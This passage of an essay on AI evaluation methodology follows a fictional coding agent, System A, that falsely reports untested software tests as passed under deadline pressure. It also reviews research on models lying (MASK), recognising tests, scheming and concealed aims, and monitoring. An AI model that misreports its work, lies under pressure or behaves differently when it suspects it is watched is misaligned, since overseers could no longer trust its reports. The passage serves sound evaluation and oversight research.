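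Researchers use "consistency" to mean different things. *SaGE* (2024) uses "semantic consistency" for making the same decision in equivalent situations, and lists other kinds from earlier research, such as consistency between a claim and its negation. System A's table compares conduct with a stated rule, and a system could fail that test while still treating every deadline alike.

Stenseke and colleagues criticise recent benchmarks for treating moral consistency as good without qualification. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) is closer to the view they oppose, arguing that coherence should be a prerequisite for alignment. It reports inconsistency rates of up to 78% when models judged closely related cases under a single moral theory. The two positions are partly compatible, because a model's statement that it is applying one theory throughout gives no reason for an exception.

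For System A, an exception might be justified in a training exercise where the developer asks for sample reports. Writing "passed (sample result, test not run)" would depart from the letter of the rule but mislead nobody. The evaluator could run the same job with and without the request for samples. If System A writes "passed" only when asked for samples, and labels the result as a sample, the exception looks justified. The 55 false reports had no such label, so they fail the openness requirement even if System A had a reason for them.

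Asking a model afterwards why it made a choice is a weak test, because it can easily give a reason that played no part in the choice, as GPT-4.1 did for its choices about dating partners. Varying the reason and checking whether the choice changes gives better evidence. But this can show only that a reason makes a difference, and the evaluator still has to judge whether it is a good one.

### Deliberate misstatement and the MASK benchmark

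*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate lies from mistakes by comparing what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a fact with a settled answer, such as the US poverty rate in a certain year.

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false. It may have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass, for instance.
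2. In separate prompts, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers fit together.
3. Another language model reads each answer and records what it claims about the fact.
4. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, *B*. If the statement under pressure, *S*, contradicts them (*S* ≠ *B*), the example counts as a lie.

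An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie. If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the method records "no belief", so no answer it gives counts as a lie either. A model that is sincerely wrong about the poverty rate loses marks for accuracy but not for honesty.

Ten leading models from early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to lie more. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time, so individual verdicts are less reliable than overall rates.

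Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its earlier statements had been honest. Its answers agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. This agreement supports the verdicts, though recognising a falsehood in hindsight doesn't prove that the model recognised it while writing.

MASK defines a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure. A dispositionalist might accept that as a useful sign of belief but would want to consider actions too, and a representationalist would want evidence from inside the model. The method also assumes that the neutral answers are sincere and that the belief stays the same under pressure. To protect the second assumption, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offered new evidence. But Sokol and colleagues found that models sometimes abandon well-known facts without any new evidence, so pressure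 could change a model's belief as well as cause the model to misstate it. MASK also relied on situations designed to produce an intention to deceive, and did not check for that intention in each answer.

In one of MASK's six types of example, the instructions give the model the relevant facts. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these examples include no neutral questions because the model already has the facts. System A also receives the relevant facts, but it could misread the tool's output, so the evaluator should still put the neutral questions to copies of each run. Suppose that, for the 55 false reports, the copies consistently answer "no" in 48 cases, contradict one another in four and consistently answer "yes" in three. By MASK's definitions, these would be 48 lies, four cases of no belief and three honest mistakes.

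These verdicts would concern the test and not the rule, which has no settled answer for MASK to use.

### Could the system tell that it was a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read records of tests and of real use and judged which was which. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

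Models rarely mention that they may be in a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used probes on six open models and could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the activations of each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's reading for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test.

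Results from such probes can also depend on how the contrasting prompts are worded. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied the same method to four models of different sizes, using different sets of contrasting prompts. Depending on the prompts, recognition appeared to rise with size, fall or show no trend. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding test items without limit would raise the generalizability coefficient only from 0.018 to 0.021, whereas adding prompt wordings could raise it to 0.541.

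The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem changed safety-related behaviour by altering models' internal signs of recognition, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues added or removed written remarks about being tested and found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and acting differently in it.

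One partial check is to remove every run in which the model mentions a test and measure the gap again. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) did this when comparing how models treat hints from users and from tools in their reasoning. The gap remained, and for some models grew slightly.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add a certain kind of label to their code more often when a task looked like a test than when it looked like real use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from their main model's reasoning, and a 7% difference between the two settings remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65.3%.

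Recognising a test could change System A's figures in either direction. The system might report more accurately because it expects someone to check, or less accurately because a false report in a simulation harms nobody. Mentioning a reviewer might itself suggest a test, which could account for part of the difference between 95 and 80. The evaluator should compare the deadline trials with records of real jobs that had a deadline and a broken tool. Similar rates of accurate reporting would count against this explanation, though real jobs also differ from the trials in other ways.

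### What behaviour can't rule out

With enough runs and well-chosen comparisons, behavioural data can make it very unlikely that chance, wording, format or inability explains mixed results. The data can't rule out that a system hides its view whenever anyone asks, because its answer to any further question could also be insincere. They also can't rule out that the system recognises a test without revealing this in what it writes, or that it follows an exception no evaluator has thought to test.

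Distinguishing a lie from a belief that changes under pressure is equally hard, because a neutral question may lead a copy of System A to check the tool's output again.

Evidence from inside a model can help with some of these cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model. An evaluator studying System A wouldn't know this in advance, and would need access to the system's activations to use this method.

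## How should evaluators report a mixed profile without claims about what is stored inside?

Even after running the right comparisons, an evaluator can easily claim more than the tests showed when describing the results in ordinary English. An evaluator could use the same logs to write "System A reported a pass for 55 tests that never ran", which records events, or "System A doesn't mind misreporting tests", which attributes an attitude.

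### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in tested contexts | It reported accurately in 45 of 100 trials with a deadline and a broken tool | Logs of the runs and a fixed rule for scoring them |
| Disposition over a stated range | Given a deadline and a broken tool, it reports accurately about half the time | Trials that sample the tasks and wordings in that range, with similar results in a second batch |
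| Belief or value as a predictive summary | It knows the test hasn't run when it reports a pass | Correct predictions of other kinds of response, better than a simpler description gives |
| Internal cause | A representation of the deadline suppresses its rule | A change to that representation that alters the reports as predicted |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. An evaluator can find an internal cause and still have no grounds for attributing a belief, since a representation may affect a model's next word and little else. A predictive summary can also be accurate when nothing inside the system corresponds to it, as with the imagined model that recounted a patient's risk factors for every question.

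Small changes of wording can move a sentence from one row to another. The present tense turns a frequency into a disposition: "System A misreported tests" covers 55 occasions, while "System A misreports tests" also covers future ones. "Prefers", "wants" and "is willing to" add an attitude. "Really" and "reveals" suggest that the attitude already existed and the test uncovered it, and "because" adds a causal claim. Each change can feel like a paraphrase, so an evaluator who has only a count could end up writing that System A misreports tests because it prefers finishing to honesty.

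### When "believes" is harmless

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urges researchers to keep in mind how these systems work before using words like "believes" and "knows" about them. He considers it harmless to say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody takes this seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. The distinction between a figure of speech and a literal claim is less clear for language models, since telling one to "think step by step" can improve its answers. But knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, he suggests, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, but it makes no sense to say they know that twinkle twinkle little.

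Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replies to readers who took him to mean that language models can't have beliefs. He says he was discussing how to use the word "belief". In his view it applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and then change what they say and do. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a chatbot that only produces text can't. He thinks the word needs fewer caveats as developers add cameras, web access or the ability to run code.

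By that standard, "believes" fits some claims about System A better than others. System A can check whether a test ran by reading the log or rerunning the test, and can change its report to match. It has no comparable way to check whether its rule is right.

### What research on apes can teach evaluators

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers delighted in such moments instead of keeping counts. Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, one of whose "sentences" consisted of 16 signs, all requesting an orange. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

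Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming relies too much on striking examples, and that its language often goes beyond its results. In one study, researchers gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the paper's title says that language models often "know" when they are being evaluated. But a model could sort transcripts correctly without recognising when it is being evaluated itself, just as an image classifier can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without detecting where its own computer is.

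In another study, a model playing a company's assistant followed an instruction to write positive comments about the company's electric vehicles. When an auditor later asked about unethical requests, the model didn't mention the instruction. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, which implies a motive, although they had observed only an omission. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may not have considered the request unethical.

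Summerfield and colleagues call a system deceptive only if it misleads someone with false information while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the facts. They advise caution with the word "deception" if an experiment can't establish both. They also recommend that researchers accompany every example with how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. They accept that mental terms can be part of a reasonable description.

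They compare a model to an actor whose convincing portrayal of a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves offstage. The comparison applies less to System A, because its developer wants to know how it behaves in the role that the evaluator tested. Their criticism of alarming cover stories is more useful here. Many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, one of which sounds sinister, and then report that it sometimes follows the sinister one. They suggest repeating the test with harmless conflicting instructions, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the sinister story hasn't added anything to the finding.

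Evaluators can also underestimate a model. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against overlooking side factors that stop a model from showing a competence it has. A report form with no box for "not run" could lead evaluators to make this mistake about System A. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors: seeing a language model as a unified subject with stable beliefs, and concluding that it understands nothing because it predicts tokens.

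*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Shanahan and colleagues' language of role-play, but this language is less neutral than it sounds for an evaluator. Both "System A was playing a careless engineer" and "System A doesn't care" go beyond the behavioural counts.

### Behaviour across realistic contexts

Friedman and Duede, who doubt that probes can identify beliefs, propose to start from what a system does in a wide range of realistic settings. They treat a language model as a participant in conversations and list four things that researchers can vary:

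- its weights, or the fixed instructions its developer gives it
- the prompt, from a plain request to an attempt at persuasion
- the tools it can use
- how much earlier text its context window holds, and what kind.

System A's evaluator varied the prompt and broke one tool. But every trial used the same weights and began with an empty context window, so the counts don't measure how System A behaves six hours into a job.

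Friedman and Duede also ask for severe tests, meaning tests that a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. Asking System A whether it accepts its rule is a very weak test of whether it follows the rule, because a system that constantly broke the rule could still say yes. Ten accurate reports out of ten would be poor evidence that System A reports accurately in at least 90% of its reviewed work, because a system with a true rate of 80% would manage that about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If the pass mark is 90 accurate reports in 100 independent runs, a system with a true rate of 80% will pass less than 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 95% about 99% of the time. A system at 88% would still pass about a third of the time, so the evaluator should state which rates the test can exclude.

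Friedman and Duede give an example of a finding that can be reported without the word "belief". In 2025 Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether single-use plastics should be banned, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the subject, faced attempts to persuade them, or read about it, both their answers and their choices had shifted. Geng and colleagues called this a change in the models' beliefs. Friedman and Duede restate it as a change in self-reports and matching behaviour as context accumulates. Both descriptions give evaluators the same practical reason to keep track of how much text a system has taken in and whether anyone has been trying to persuade it.

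This approach limits conclusions to the contexts tested. Friedman and Duede accept that good behaviour in one context doesn't guarantee it in another, and they regard slow, piecemeal progress as appropriate for a technology with such high stakes. A developer who has to release a product soon may find that less reassuring, which is a reason for evaluators to state the range of contexts they have covered.

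### How developers word their findings

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares the values that three Claude models express in 20 languages. The researchers took 3,307 values from an earlier study and grouped them by hand into 339. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, about 5,000 for each combination of model and language, and had Claude label each value as present or absent. A statistical procedure found which values tend to appear together and arranged them along four axes, including one from deference to caution and another from warmth to rigour. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

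Together the four axes account for 15% of the variation, so a model's position on them leaves out most of what varies between conversations. The differences between models are also small. On average, Sonnet 4.6 sits 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 sits 0.24 towards caution. If both models' conversations follow bell curves of about the same width, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation will be the more cautious of the two about 61% of the time:

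Φ[(0.14 + 0.24)/√2] ≈ 0.61.

Over thousands of conversations that is a clear difference, but it is a poor guide to any one of them.

Most of the study's wording fits this evidence. "Expresses" describes what Claude wrote, and "leans toward" describes a disposition over a range that the researchers specify. But they also write that "Claude's values shift across models and languages", which a reader could take to mean that Claude cares about different things in Arabic and in English. To support that, the researchers would need to show that a language's position on the axes predicts something else, such as whether Claude reports an unwelcome result. They found that the profiles match the impressions of users and staff, which is some evidence that the labels track real behaviour. But Claude's Hindi and Arabic replies counted as warm partly because of their polite language, so part of the difference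 may come from conventions of politeness. Anthropic mentions conversational norms as a possible explanation.

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks, mix several kinds of claim. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that particular metrics have improved since Sonnet 4.6, and also that the model falls short of "the levels of alignment shown by more capable recent models". The first claim compares test scores. The second treats alignment as a single quantity, which requires evidence that the separate measures rise and fall together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states in summary that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Writing that the tests found none would have made it clearer that they could have missed some.

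OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, comes closer to reporting a plain count. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior" as an earlier model, Sol. Readers need both counts to judge how precise this ratio is. If Sol had received 20 flags and Astra 10, and the flags were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.23 to 1.07, so there might be no real difference. With 2,000 and 1,000 flags, it would run from 0.46 to 0.54.

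| Wording | Model | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| "roughly half as many flags" | GPT-6 Astra | Frequency |
| "leans toward" caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | Disposition |
| "shows no new concerning alignment properties" | Claude Opus 5 | Disposition, with no range stated in the sentence |
| "levels of alignment shown by" other models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Predictive summary |
| "Claude's values shift" | Three Claude models | Predictive summary |

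None of these phrases attributes the behaviour to a particular internal cause. OpenAI comes closest when it calls model alignment its primary lever for preventing misaligned behaviour, but that describes its strategy rather than a finding.

Outside critics have objected to the same slips. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* dismisses, in strong language, any qualitative claim about alignment that rests on counts from everyday tasks, whether OpenAI or Anthropic makes it. This objection is fair when the claim extends to rare situations with much more at stake, but it goes too far when the claim is about everyday tasks, which the counts do measure. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* calls the card thorough and honest about its limits but finds some of its verdicts "more confident than the methods warrant". One reason is that the AI graders came largely from the same family as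 the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same worry applies to the study of values, in which Claude labelled Claude's conversations.

Tests change too. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A figure cited from that card is therefore hard to interpret without the version of the test.

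### A model report on System A

The report below uses System A's original counts. The follow-up results are as fictional as the system.

> The evaluator tested System A, build 3.1, on 1–3 October 2026 with version 2 of the reporting tests. System A ran with its developer's default instructions and tools at a temperature of 1, and every run began with an empty context window. The stated principle is that a coding agent should report a software test as passed only if it has run the test.

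| Setting | Trials out of 100 in line with the principle | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks whether it accepts the principle | 100 | 96–100 |
| It advises someone else | 96 | 90–98 |
| Its own work, with a reviewer mentioned | 95 | 89–98 |
| Its own work, with no reviewer mentioned | 80 | 71–87 |
| Its own work, under a deadline with a broken test tool | 45 | 36–55 |

> System A affirmed its reporting rule whenever the evaluator asked and kept it in most of its ordinary work, but broke it in about half of the trials that combined a deadline with a broken test tool. Accurate reports were 15 percentage points more common when a reviewer was mentioned (95% interval 6 to 24) and 35 points less common when a deadline was combined with a broken tool (22 to 48). The evaluator did not vary the deadline and the tool separately. Wording, inability and misunderstanding are unlikely explanations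 for the low rate. Ten other wordings of the deadline task produced 46 accurate reports in 100 runs, with between 3 and 6 in ten for each wording. With the same broken tool and no deadline, System A correctly stated which tests had run in 98 of 100 runs, and it applied the principle correctly to all 12 cases that the evaluator described. In 48 of the 55 runs that ended in a false report, copies taken just before the report consistently answered that the test had not run. The copies contradicted one another in four runs and consistently answered that it had run in three. System A may have recognised the trials as tests, or may follow an exception that the evaluator did not think of. These rates apply to single tasks of this kind with this build, and four of the five settings used only one wording. The results do not support predictions about what System A will do under a deadline with a reviewer,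 late in a long job, or after a change to its weights or instructions.

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula,

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. The simpler standard error would be zero for 100 successes in 100 runs, as if System A could never fail. Wilson's formula allows for a true rate as low as 96%. It covers only the variation between runs, which is why the report also mentions how many wordings the evaluator used.

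Nearly every sentence in the report is about frequencies. The evaluator could defend a claim about the model's disposition in the deadline setting, where ten further wordings gave much the same result. An evaluator who classifies 48 of the false reports as lies should say that the classification follows MASK's definition.

A developer who read only "It does not really believe the rule" would probably expect System A to do badly everywhere, but it reported accurately 95 times in 100 when its work was reviewed. The sentence also picks one of several explanations that fit the counts. "System A is committed to accurate reporting, with occasional lapses" is no better, because System A made false reports in about half of the deadline trials.

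### Concealed aims

A report like this could miss a system's intention to break its rule later, even though that would matter most. A system that expects evaluators to be watching could have a perfect record despite that intention, and only evidence from inside the system might expose it.

If a system files no false reports in 500 independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate of false reports under those conditions is below about 0.6% (1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006). The evaluator should report "no false reports in 500 trials" rather than call the system "honest", because "honest" extends the result to conditions that the system may be able to tell apart from the tests.

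An evaluator with access to System A's activations could add internal evidence to the four kinds of claim, such as "Shifting a representation from 'did not run' to 'ran' turned 31 of 45 accurate reports into false ones." That would be evidence of an internal cause, but it wouldn't by itself establish an aim. Behaviour can also help researchers decide where to look inside. Friedman and Duede cite an example from neuroscience. Researchers had studied electric fish by applying signals to the whole body. When the researchers watched the fish hunt, they learned that prey produce much narrower signals, and by imitating those signals they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

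Summerfield and colleagues argue that the potentially catastrophic consequences of scheming don't justify treating any sign of it as evidence, as some researchers would. A developer can still guard against a concealed aim without believing that one exists. Suppose the chance of such an aim is 5% and the harm would cost 100 times as much as the monitoring that would prevent it. The expected loss without monitoring is then five times the cost of monitoring. OpenAI, for example, monitors all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment for misaligned behaviour, without needing to determine first what aims Astra has. The evaluator's job is to estimate the probability accurately, since inflating it to make the developer act would make the expected loss wrong.

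### Predictions that need mental terms

One objection to avoiding mental terms is that evaluators lose useful predictions. Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted capable models' answers to many kinds of question. A list of counts also cannot provide two further benefits they suggest such attributions could have: making a system's decisions easier for users to follow, and letting developers train what lies behind a behaviour instead of correcting outputs one by one.

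An evaluator has good reason to keep a predictive summary if it gives the developer information that the counts don't. In 48 cases, copies of System A agreed that a test hadn't run and then falsely reported that it had passed. "System A knew the test hadn't run" predicts that new copies will advise a colleague to rerun the test and will turn down an even bet that it ran. "System A writes 'passed' when it is short of time" predicts neither. If the evaluator records both predictions in advance and 44 of the 48 new copies give the advice, the developer has learned something from "knew" that the counts couldn't show. Anyone worried about the word's other implications could mark it with an asterisk, as Schwitzgebel does.

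The description "System A believes its rule" predicts behaviour much less accurately, since most of its predictions are wrong when there is a deadline. An evaluator can therefore reasonably use a mental term such as "believes" to report what System A takes to be true about a test, and a table to report its attitude to the rule.

Some useful predictions don't need mental terms. Friedman and Duede describe research which found that language models' false statements read measurably more like stories than their true ones. A user can check story-like answers more carefully without deciding whether the model believes them.

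Friedman and Duede also discuss mindshaping, the view that people attribute beliefs and values partly to influence one another. For example, telling someone she is a careful colleague gives her a standard to live up to. They have no objection to using attributions on language models in this way if it works, which evaluators can test by measuring behaviour. An evaluator could add "You value accurate reports" to half of System A's deadline runs and compare the rates of accurate reports. If accuracy is higher with the sentence, the developer has a reason to keep it in the instructions, though the result wouldn't show that the system valued accurate reports beforehand.
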